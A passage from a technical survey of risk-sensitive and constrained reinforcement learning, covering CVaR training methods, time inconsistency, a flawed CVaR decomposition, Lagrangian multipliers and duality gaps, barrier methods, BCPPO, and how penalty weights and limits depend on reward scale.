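Luo and Delage describe two other remedies that convert the CVaR objective into rewards at each step, so that every episode contributes. *Predictive CVaR* multiplies each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail. *Return capping* replaces the return G with the smaller of G and the best policy's VaR, which removes any incentive to improve episodes that are already good enough. The cap therefore depends on the policy that training is supposed to find.

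Their own method exploits the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They replace part of the CVaR objective with this average, which leaves the objective's value unchanged but allows a different training procedure:

1. A neural network learns the quantiles of the future return from each state.
2. For each episode, the algorithm draws a level between 0 and α and sets the corresponding quantile as a target.
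3. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target, adjusts for discounting, and finds the level at which the new state's quantile matches what remains.
4. It makes an action more likely if the share of predicted outcomes below the target is smaller than the current level, and less likely if it is larger.

Good episodes now affect the policy too. The procedure has not been proven to converge from an arbitrary starting policy, but the weight on the VaR part can fall to zero during training, which leaves the standard CVaR gradient.

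Luo and Delage tested the new method with ten random seeds per task. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and one square on the short path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy at α = 0.1. Predictive CVaR earned some reward and then failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the safe path with every seed, even though the experimenters gave it the correct cap. The new method quickly settled on the safe path.

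In a moon-landing task at α = 0.2, where landing on the right added noise with a standard deviation of 100, only the new method landed on the left almost every time. It also achieved the highest CVaR. The difference was smaller on a pole-balancing task, where the standard CVaR method learned to avoid the noisy region but took longer.

Luo and Delage left out Ant and HalfCheetah, two of the three robots that Granados and Pacheco used, because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. For such policies, a low rate of entering the noisy region is weak evidence of caution.

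Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail altogether. They want the total cost of an episode to exceed a limit ℓ with probability at most ε. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean cost μ and its standard deviation σ, provided that μ is below ℓ:

Pr(cost > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For ε = 0.02, the bound guarantees compliance if the mean is at least seven standard deviations below the limit. About two would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, but the bound is much more cautious because it makes no assumption about the distribution. Its advantage is that every episode with a cost helps to estimate μ and σ. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows in proportion to 1/ε, whereas that of the Cantelli estimate depends on the share of episodes with any cost. The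 advantage therefore disappears if costs are as rare as violations. Using the variance also makes the gradient biased again, though the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

They tested the method on a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot navigating around hazards (PointGoal) and a small frozen-lake grid (IcyLake), with 30 seeds each. The table gives the average reward and the average share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, when the target was at most 2%.

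| Task | Cantelli constraint | CVaR constraint | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, reward 81 | 3.8%, reward 123 | 69.4%, reward 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 51.2%, reward 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, reward 0.67 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 | 30.8%, reward 1.0 |

The Cantelli method met the target with every seed on EcoAnt and with 87% of seeds on each of the other two tasks. The CVaR method met it with no seeds on EcoAnt and with 87% and 53% of seeds on the other two. In theory, any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the 2% limit, so the 3.8% on EcoAnt means training failed to enforce the constraint. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the tail estimate may not be the only cause.

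The safer results came with much lower reward, and some of that loss was unnecessary, since on EcoAnt the Cantelli method violated the limit only a tenth as often as it was allowed to. But assuming a normal distribution to recover the reward would be dangerous. The mean cost was typically about six standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, the violation rate at that distance would be around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

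### Judging risk once or at every step

All the CVaRs so far apply to the whole return, as seen from the start of the episode. This is *static* risk. *Dynamic* risk instead applies the measure at every step, working backwards from the end:

v(s) = CVaR[r + γ v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Dynamic risk has the step-by-step structure of an ordinary Bellman equation, but the result no longer describes the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose each of two steps costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. At α = 0.1, the nested calculation gives −10 for the second step and −20 for both. Static CVaR is −11, because both losses occur in only one episode in a hundred. Over ten such steps, the nested value is −100, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion.

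Static risk remains easy to interpret, but the best action can depend on how the episode has gone so far. Suppose an agent receives 20 or 0 on a coin toss, then chooses between a guaranteed 3 and a second toss that pays 10 or −2. Its objective is the expected return plus CVaR at α = 0.25.

| Plan | Expected return | CVaR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain 3 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Always gamble | 14 | −2 | 12 |
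| Gamble only after winning 20 | 13.5 | 3 | 16.5 |

The best plan requires the agent to remember the first toss. After winning 20, it will finish with at least 18 even if it loses the gamble, so the gamble cannot affect the worst quarter of episodes. A policy without that memory can score at most 16. This is a better use of memory than in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's variance example, where a lucky agent turned down a free reward.

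The example also shows *time inconsistency*, which means that a plan chosen at the start can look wrong partway through. If the agent wins 20 and then applies the same objective to the rewards still to come, the certain 3 scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the gamble scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the agent would abandon the plan that was best at the start. An agent using dynamic risk avoids this by applying the same test at every step, but it always takes the certain reward and so never reaches 16.5.

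Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show how to reduce the static problem to an ordinary one by extending the state (average value at risk is another name for CVaR). In terms of returns, the method works as follows:

1. Fix the threshold y from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.
2. Add the reward gathered so far to the state.
3. Give no reward until the end of the episode, then subtract any shortfall of the total below y.
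4. Solve this problem as usual, and repeat for other values of y to find the best.

With y fixed and the running total in the state, later decisions no longer conflict with the original plan. But the running total is continuous, and the agent receives no feedback until the episode ends. Many practical methods, including that of Luo and Delage, therefore use a policy that depends only on the current state, without the running total. Using the running total also requires observing rewards after deployment, which may be impossible if they came from a simulator during training.

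### A decomposition that overstates safety

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a more convenient method, which adds the current risk level, instead of the accumulated reward, to the state. The level lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a grid. Several later algorithms use this method, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues show that the method can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is.

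In the counterexample, α is 0.5, and the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the agent can take a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the safe action, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. CVaR is then (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14, so the safe action is best.

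In the decomposition, the opponent who changes probabilities first chooses a weight ζ for state 1, leaving 1 − ζ for state 2. In this example, the correct risk level within state 1 is also ζ. Each action's value is then ζ times its CVaR at level ζ, plus (1 − ζ) × 10.

| Weight ζ on state 1 | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

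For a fixed action, the opponent picks the weight that gives the lowest value, which yields the correct CVaR of −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The flawed method lets the agent pick the better action after seeing the weight. The opponent's best choice is then 0.6, and the method gives a CVaR of 4. No policy can achieve this, because a policy's action in state 1 must be fixed before the opponent chooses. At a weight of 0.6 the two actions have the same value, so an algorithm could even select the gamble.

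Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the error because the decomposition works for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when used to find the best one. The VaR decomposition works for both, because its risk levels are chosen to help the agent rather than oppose it, so the order in which the risk levels and the policy are chosen does not matter. The error also does not affect the method of adding the accumulated reward to the state.

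Godbout and Durand trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the risk level, and use the same analysis to show that one such policy cannot always serve every risk level. They also prove that the decomposition never gives a value below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Someone checking a trained policy can avoid the problem by running it and averaging its worst returns. In the counterexample, the worst half of the gamble's returns would average about −14, while the decomposition gives 4.

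## How does a safety constraint become a penalty, and what sets its weight?

The constrained Markov decision process sets a limit δ on C(π), the expected sum of costs under policy π. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ δ

The standard method turns the constraint back into a penalty and lets the training algorithm find the weight.

### The Lagrangian loop

The *Lagrangian* of this problem is

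L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − δ)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. Since J and C are both expected sums over steps, the best policy for a fixed λ is the one that ordinary reinforcement learning finds when the reward at each step is the task reward minus λ times the cost. Training repeats two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on this combined reward.
2. Measure the policy's cost and change λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − δ)), where η is a step size.

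The multiplier λ therefore rises while the policy breaches the limit and falls while the policy is within it. As Ramirez and colleagues note, a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero, so λ keeps its starting value. This method is widely used, and Safe RLHF applies it to language models.

### Two policies and a limit

Suppose an agent has only two policies. The fast policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0.3, the safe policy earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. If the agent chooses at random before each episode, picking the fast policy with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 0.3p. The limit caps p at 1/3, so the best permitted expected reward is 6.

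The Lagrangian scores the two policies as follows.

| λ | Fast policy: 10 − 0.2λ | Safe policy: 4 + 0.1λ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Fast |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | Fast |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 30 | 4 | 7 | Safe |

If the weight is below 20, the agent always uses the fast policy, which reaches three times the limit. Above 20, it always uses the safe policy and earns 4 instead of the 6 it would earn with the right mixture. At exactly 20, every mixture scores 6, and so does the fast policy on its own, so no fixed weight makes the right mixture the only best choice.

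The loop does better when its policies are averaged over rounds. With η = 10, λ rises by 2 after each round with the fast policy and falls by 1 after each round with the safe one. Starting from zero, λ reaches 20 after ten rounds, all of which breach the constraint. If ties go to the fast policy, the agent then repeats the sequence fast, safe, safe, while λ goes from 20 to 22, 21 and back to 20. Over each cycle the average cost is 0.1 and the average reward is 6, which is the best result the constraint permits. But stopping training and keeping the latest policy yields either the fast one or the safe one, not the average.

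### Zero duality gap

A policy within the limit never loses anything from the term −λ(C(π) − δ), so for any λ, the highest score on the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the best permitted reward. The lowest of these bounds is the *dual value*, and the difference between it and the best permitted reward is the *duality gap*. In the example, the lowest bound is 6, at λ = 20, which equals the best permitted reward, so the gap is zero.

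Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds for every problem of this kind with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. Their proof works with occupancy measures instead:

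1. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure d.
2. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. Its reward and cost are therefore also the averages of theirs.
3. So if one limit allows a reward of J₁ and another allows J₂, the limit halfway between them allows at least the reward halfway between. The best reward, plotted against the limit, is a concave curve.
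4. A standard theorem says that the gap is zero when this curve is concave and Slater's condition holds.

In the two-policy example, the curve is a straight line from a reward of 4 at a limit of 0 to a reward of 10 at a limit of 0.3. Its slope, 6/0.3 = 20, is the multiplier. The correct λ is therefore the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra permitted cost.

Slater's condition rules out a limit of zero, which SB-TRPO favours for damage that must never happen, because no policy can go below zero if costs are never negative. The theorem also assumes that any policy can be chosen, but a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate every policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They concede that most networks in use don't meet this approximation condition, because those networks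 output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

One test of the theory used a grid where an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The shortest path crosses the unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm performed the first step of the loop, and closed more slowly when a single gradient step replaced the algorithm. Forcing the policy to treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

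### When the right multiplier gives the wrong policy

A zero gap means only that two numbers are equal, so it doesn't identify which of the policies that maximise the Lagrangian also obeys the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with an agent that has to monitor two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base.

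Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But suppose we give the agent 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, it returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in the region with that weight forever. If both weights equal 1, which is the correct multiplier, every policy earns the same reward, so maximising it need not solve the problem.

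Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while a constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. At the correct multiplier, both kinds of policy maximise the Lagrangian, so they tie.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training:

1. During training, draw many different values of λ and train one policy that receives λ as an input along with the state.
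2. In use, start with λ at zero, run the policy for a short period, update λ from the measured result, and continue.

The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. When the shortfall in one region is large enough, the policy switches to that region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

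Leaving the ordinary loop running would also satisfy the constraints on average, but it reacts slowly because the policy has to relearn its behaviour each time λ changes. In the two-region problem, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after λ₁ rose above 1. During that delay λ₁ overshot, which made the temporary breaches larger. Another option is to store every policy the loop produces and pick one at random to use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

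Giving the policy λ as an input also helps with reuse. Because the limit does not affect how policies rank at a given λ, the same trained policy can be used with a different limit, as long as training covered the values of λ that the new limit requires. However, the system has to measure its costs while in use, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so in the two-policy example every third episode would still have a cost of 0.3.

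### Barriers and budgets

A logarithmic barrier, which Chehade and colleagues use for exposure to hazards, avoids the tie in a different way. Here it replaces the multiplier term:

maximise J(π) + μ log(δ − C(π))

With μ = 0.2, the best mixture in the two-policy example uses the fast policy 30% of the time, at a cost of 0.09 and a reward of 5.8. With μ = 0.02, the cost is 0.099 and the reward is 5.98. Each μ gives a single best mixture, which approaches the right one as μ shrinks. This happens because the barrier's slope, μ/(δ − C), acts as a penalty weight that adjusts to the policy's cost. At both solutions the slope is 20, the correct multiplier.

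The barrier is undefined once the cost reaches the limit, so training has to start from a policy that already complies. Noise in the cost estimate is also a problem. At a true cost of 0.09, about 35% of ten-episode batches would contain four or more fast episodes, which puts the estimated cost over 0.1.

Other methods keep a running total of the cost in the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott do with the reward for CVaR. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) lowers the reward when the total exceeds the limit, and argues that knowing the exact cost so far makes it easier to trace a breach to particular actions. A stricter version by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity after a breach, to keep every episode within the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces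 the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove bounds on the lost reward and the constraint violation during learning. Limiting every episode can reduce the achievable reward. If the fast policy has a cost of 0.3 in every episode, a limit of 0.1 per episode rules it out completely, and the best permitted reward drops from 6 to 4.

### When the constraint is itself risk-sensitive

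The zero-gap proof requires reward and cost to be linear in the occupancy measure, and most risk measures are not. In *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) study a constraint on entropic utility and warn that strong duality (a zero gap) may not hold.

In the two-policy example, suppose the fast policy costs exactly 0.3 in every episode, and we limit the entropic risk of the cost, (1/10) log E[exp(10 × cost)], to 0.1. The risk is still 0.3 for the fast policy and 0 for the safe one, so the loop still uses the fast policy a third of the time. But the entropic risk of that mixture is 0.20, twice the limit. The loop exceeds the limit because it averages the risks of the separate policies, and the risk of a mixture can be higher than that average. The limit allows the fast policy in only 9% of episodes, for a reward of 4.54. The dual value is still 6,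 so the gap is 1.46. At λ = 20, the 9% mixture no longer ties with the pure policies, because it scores 4.54 and they each score 6.

In this case, taking exponentials closes the gap by turning the constraint into a limit of about 2.72 on E[exp(10 × cost)], which is an ordinary average over episodes. However, the exponential of an episode's total cost is not a sum over steps, so the agent has to track the running total.

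Ghosh and Moharrami likewise add a running budget to the state, after showing that a policy without this memory can be suboptimal. They also cap the multiplier, because without strong duality they cannot otherwise show that it stays bounded. Their algorithm's total lost reward and total breach over K episodes grow no faster than K^(3/4), compared with K^(1/2) for ordinary constraints, so halving the bound on the average breach takes 16 times as many episodes instead of 4. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, reaching about 22,000 for ten steps at a risk parameter of −1. They assume, without proof, that a policy that sees the state and the budget can solve the problem.

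Duality can also fail when the environment itself is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the agent plans for the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

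A partial solution exists for *optimised certainty equivalents*, a family of risk measures that *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes as including entropic risk, mean-variance and CVaR. Each has the form

max over t of { t + E[g(X − t)] }

for some function g. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR is one case. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies these measures to per-step rewards and costs rather than to whole returns. Once t is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one with altered rewards, and the result of Paternain and colleagues applies. The method therefore uses a multiplier for the constraints but searches over t separately, which is why its Lagrangian is called partial. The answer is exact if Slater's condition holds for every t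 in some region around the best one. Nobody knows that region in advance, and whether duality holds without this assumption is an open question.

The experiments compared this method with unconstrained PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. They used a simple simulated robot in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks with separate cost signals. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

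| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constraint removed every violation, but on Button it also removed almost all the reward. These results don't show much about tail risk, though, because the constraint signal in these tasks is either 0 or 1 at each step. If the signal is 1 on a fraction q of steps, its average over the worst fraction β of steps is q/β (for q below β). Limiting that average is the same as setting a tighter limit on the ordinary average.

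### BCPPO: a penalty for uncertain cost predictions

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) keeps the constraint on average cost and adds a penalty for actions whose cost is hard to predict. It trains five networks to predict the future cost of an action, each on a different random selection of the data. The standard deviation σ of the five predictions measures how much they disagree. Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula then converts σ into the expected amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold. Because the threshold moves with the mean and spread of the predictions, the formula reduces to a constant times σ, and with the default settings the penalty is about 0.0022σ.

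This penalty is added to the cost, and λ multiplies the total. A PID controller sets λ from the current breach, the sum of past breaches and the latest change. While λ is at zero or its cap of 50, the controller stops the sum of past breaches from pushing λ further in the same direction. Otherwise λ could stay there long after the cost had changed.

Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, 175 runs in all. They replaced the tasks' own costs with a small cost for large actions and an occasional cost spike. Three of the methods are listed below, each with its average return and then its tail cost.

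| Task | BCPPO | PPO weighted towards the worst episodes | PPO with an ordinary multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 17.4; 0.17 | 17.1; 0.05 | 18.8; 2.01 |
| Button | 15.3; 0.25 | 14.2; 0.28 | 14.8; 1.35 |
| Push | 0.72; 0.20 | 0.19; 0.28 | 0.41; 1.33 |
| Hopper | 773; 0.013 | 607; 0.009 | 3,498; 0.099 |
| Ant | 1,287; 0.16 | 910; 0.07 | 3,943; 0.54 |

No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons, and better on one but worse on the other in the remaining 17. Only three comparisons had 95% intervals that favoured it on both. The tail cost is a rough measure because it comes from only the worst of 20 evaluation episodes.

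The disagreement penalty may have contributed little to this performance. λ multiplies the penalty, so the penalty has no effect when λ is zero, and on Ant λ was positive in only 0.1% of logged updates. In shorter runs, removing the penalty improved some results and worsened others. Removing the safeguard on the accumulated sum raised the average tail cost on all three tasks tested, from 0.41 to 0.67 on Button, though results varied widely between seeds. How the controller set the weight therefore had a more consistent effect than the new penalty did.

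In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met the limit on average cost while its tail cost exceeded it.

### Constraints or fixed penalties?

A fixed penalty is attractive because it gives a single objective that any standard training algorithm can optimise, and moderate tuning often produces an acceptable compromise. Multipliers make training less stable because they can oscillate, as in the two-policy example, or drift when estimates of the cost are noisy. Ramirez and colleagues used a multiplier to solve the earlier problem with cos x and sin x, which no fixed weight could solve, but they had to add a controller to damp its movements because the plain loop does not converge on that problem.

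A fixed penalty also works when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the safe policy had a cost of 0.15 instead of 0. With a limit of 0.1, λ would rise forever. By the time it reached 1,000, reducing the cost by 0.001 would be worth a full unit of reward, and the agent would have little incentive to do its task well. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet. A cap like BCPPO's stops the growth, but once λ reaches the cap, the objective again has a fixed penalty whose weight somebody had to choose.

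However, Ramirez and colleagues stress that finding a good fixed weight takes a lot of computation, since each attempt requires a full training run. In their first example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for the right weight took seven runs. In the second, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 numbers spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84% with a multiplier, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The multiplier added less than 2% to the training time in the first example and about 5% in the second.

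They also argue that fixed penalties make it too easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a limit from 0.1 to 0.2 is a visible change of policy, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. Neither approach ensures that a system that complies in training will comply in use, but a stated limit at least gives an auditor something to check.

Finally, they argue that penalty weights rarely transfer from one problem to another, while limits transfer more easily because they are in the units of the harm itself. Suppose a second training run produces a better fast policy, which earns 13 at the same cost of 0.3. The exchange rate is now (13 − 4)/0.3 = 30. With the old weight of 20, the new fast policy scores 13 − 6 = 7 and the safe one scores 4, so the agent always chooses the fast policy, whose cost is three times the limit. The limit of 0.1 needs no change, and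 the loop would find the new multiplier automatically.

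## Which parts of a risk term are independent of training?

In the example of the improved fast policy, a second training run made the old penalty weight wrong, but the limit and the definition of risk stayed the same. So the parts of a penalty cρ(π) depend on training to different degrees. The *definition* is what ρ measures, such as the share of discounted time in a hazard zone. The *estimator* is the procedure or trained model that computes ρ for a given policy. The *weight* c is how much reward to give up per unit of risk.

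### The definition

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in general as maximising some functional of the return. The return depends on the policy and its environment, not on the algorithm that produced the policy. If an engineer writes a controller by hand and a neural network learns to take the same actions with the same probabilities, both have the same return variance, CVaR and exposure to every hazard.

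An occupancy-based functional can give the same score to policies with different return variances, because the occupancy measure pools all episodes. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) states more generally that every policy, even one that uses memory, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state.

A risk term's definition is complete only if it fixes the discount factor and the starting conditions. If a robot enters a hazard zone at its eleventh step and stays there, its exposure is γ¹⁰, which is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. Exposure would therefore differ between two training runs with different discount factors, even if the robot behaved identically, unless the risk term has its own discount factor.

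Some training penalties depend on more than the policy's behaviour. BCPPO penalises disagreement among five networks, so the same policy would receive a different penalty if those networks had been trained on different data.

### The estimator

Someone still has to compute each policy's score. Running 1,000 episodes and averaging the time in the zone works for any policy, though it needs new episodes each time. A trained estimator, such as a *risk critic* (a network that learns to predict a policy's risk from each state), is harder to reuse. A critic trained on route C would predict zero exposure from the starting point, and it would still predict zero if the robot switched to route A, which has an exposure of 0.3.

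Di Castro and colleagues train a critic to estimate risks of the form E[f(G − J)], where the designer chooses f. Each policy needs a new estimate even if f stays fixed, because J is the policy's own expected return.

Di Castro and colleagues also show how to obtain f from simulations, using a gambler who bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The risk is the probability of going bankrupt within a set number of bets. For three bets, this is 0.625 if the gambler starts with $1 and zero if the gambler starts with $4. Variance gives the opposite ranking, since the amount left after three bets has a variance of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. They simulate the game and fit a curve that predicts the probability of bankruptcy from the gap between the actual and expected return. Suppose the gambler now loses 60% of bets. This definition of risk still applies, and gives 0.744 for a gambler with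 $1, but someone would have to simulate the new game and fit the curve again.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows what happens to a risk score when the policy's action probabilities stay fixed and one other thing changes. "Yes" means the true score can change, and "estimate only" means only the estimate of it can change.

| Risk term | Training algorithm | Task reward | Dynamics | Reference policy | Data behind the estimator |
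|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return variance | No | Yes | Yes | No | Estimate only |
| CVaR of return | No | Yes | Yes | No | Estimate only |
| Hazard exposure | No | No | Yes | No | Estimate only |
| Divergence from a reference policy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Estimate only |
| Learned cost model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A different training algorithm usually produces a different policy, which has a different risk. The table separates this indirect effect from any direct effect of the algorithm on the score.

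Route B returns 14 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. If the designers change the task reward so that the loss is 30 instead of 20, the same behaviour's variance rises from 104.04 to 174.24 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from −20 to −30, but its exposure to the hazard zone is still zero.

New dynamics can affect every row. If a wet floor doubles the probability of B's disaster to 0.2, the variance rises to 184.96 and CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from −3 to −20. CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at −20, because the worst tenth of episodes were already all disasters. Chehade and colleagues note that changed dynamics can require new occupancy estimates even when nobody retrains the policies.

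Divergence depends on the reference. The penalty favoured route A earlier because the operators usually took it. If they had used all three routes equally often, the divergence would be 1.10 for each, and the penalty would not affect the ranking of the routes.

The designer also has to decide whether the reference is a policy or a record of its behaviour, such as the demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues suggest. Suppose the demonstrator spent 10% of its time on a slope, and a slippery floor raises this to 20%. The demonstrator now has a divergence of 0.04 from the old record, even though its policy has not changed.

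With a learned cost model, new data can change the true score as well as the estimate. More episodes bring an estimate of return variance closer to a fixed value. But a learned cost model defines the cost of each step, so retraining it on different data changes which policies count as risky. The "no" under "training algorithm" assumes that the model is frozen. If the model learns from data collected while training the policy, changing the algorithm also changes the model.

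### How the weight depends on the scale of rewards

Suppose the designers multiply every task reward by a positive number k, perhaps by measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds. This should not change which policy is best, so the risk term's weight has to change to preserve the ranking of policies.

- Return variance grows by k². The new objective is kJ − c′k²Var[G] = k(J − c′k Var[G]), which ranks policies as before if c′ = c/k.
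- CVaR grows by k, because it satisfies homogeneity. The new objective is kJ + c′k CVaR = k(J + c′CVaR), so c′ = c.
- A separate cost C stays the same. The new objective is kJ − c′C = k(J − (c′/k)C), so c′ = kc.

A limit follows the units of the risk itself.

| Risk | New weight | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Return variance | c/k | k²δ |
| Negative CVaR of return | c | kδ |
| Separate cost, hazard exposure or divergence | kc | δ |

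For a separate cost, the limit therefore carries over where the weight does not.

Keeping the old weights after rescaling the rewards can make the robot choose a worse route. With a variance weight of 0.04 and an exposure weight of 15, the combined objective ranked route C first. If the designers multiply the rewards by 10 and keep both weights, the scores are 95.5 for A, −310.16 for B and 70 for C, so the robot takes A, through the hazard zone. With the corrected weights, 0.004 and 150, the scores are 55, 64.4 and 70, so C ranks first again.

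The same problem affects algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated robot with a cost limit of 25 and with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The best policy is the same at all three scales, but the correct multiplier is 100 times larger at 10 than at 0.1. With the same controller settings, training differed greatly between scales, and at the largest scale the multiplier did not reach its full value. Stooke and colleagues then rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical at all three scales. They add that the balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably within a single run.

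Most changes of task don't multiply every reward by the same number, so there is usually no formula for the new weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) show in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* how hard it can be to find a suitable weight by searching. They wanted an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

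With the marker requirement alone, every weight met the target, and many weights up to 2 also performed well on the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights met both targets and performed well. Their marker weights were 0.1 and 0.25, so most of the marker weights that had worked alone no longer did. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations succeeded, though a finer search might have found some that did.

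Limits can also depend on training if the cost has no natural unit. Roy and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained an unconstrained policy to find typical costs before choosing a limit. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by using costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so "stay out of lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. A designer can choose this limit before training, but a policy may not be able to meet it in a new environment.

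### Which risk terms are ordinary rewards?

Reuse would be easiest if a designer could write a risk term as an ordinary per-step reward and add it to any task. Such a reward is *Markovian*: it depends only on the current state and action. Hazard exposure can take this form. Since J(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ), subtracting c times the exposure is the same as subtracting c(1 − γ) from the reward at each step in the zone. With c = 15 and γ = 0.9, the robot's reward falls by 1.5 at each of these steps. The same calculation works for any risk that is linear in the occupancy measure, including the expected sum of a separate cost function.

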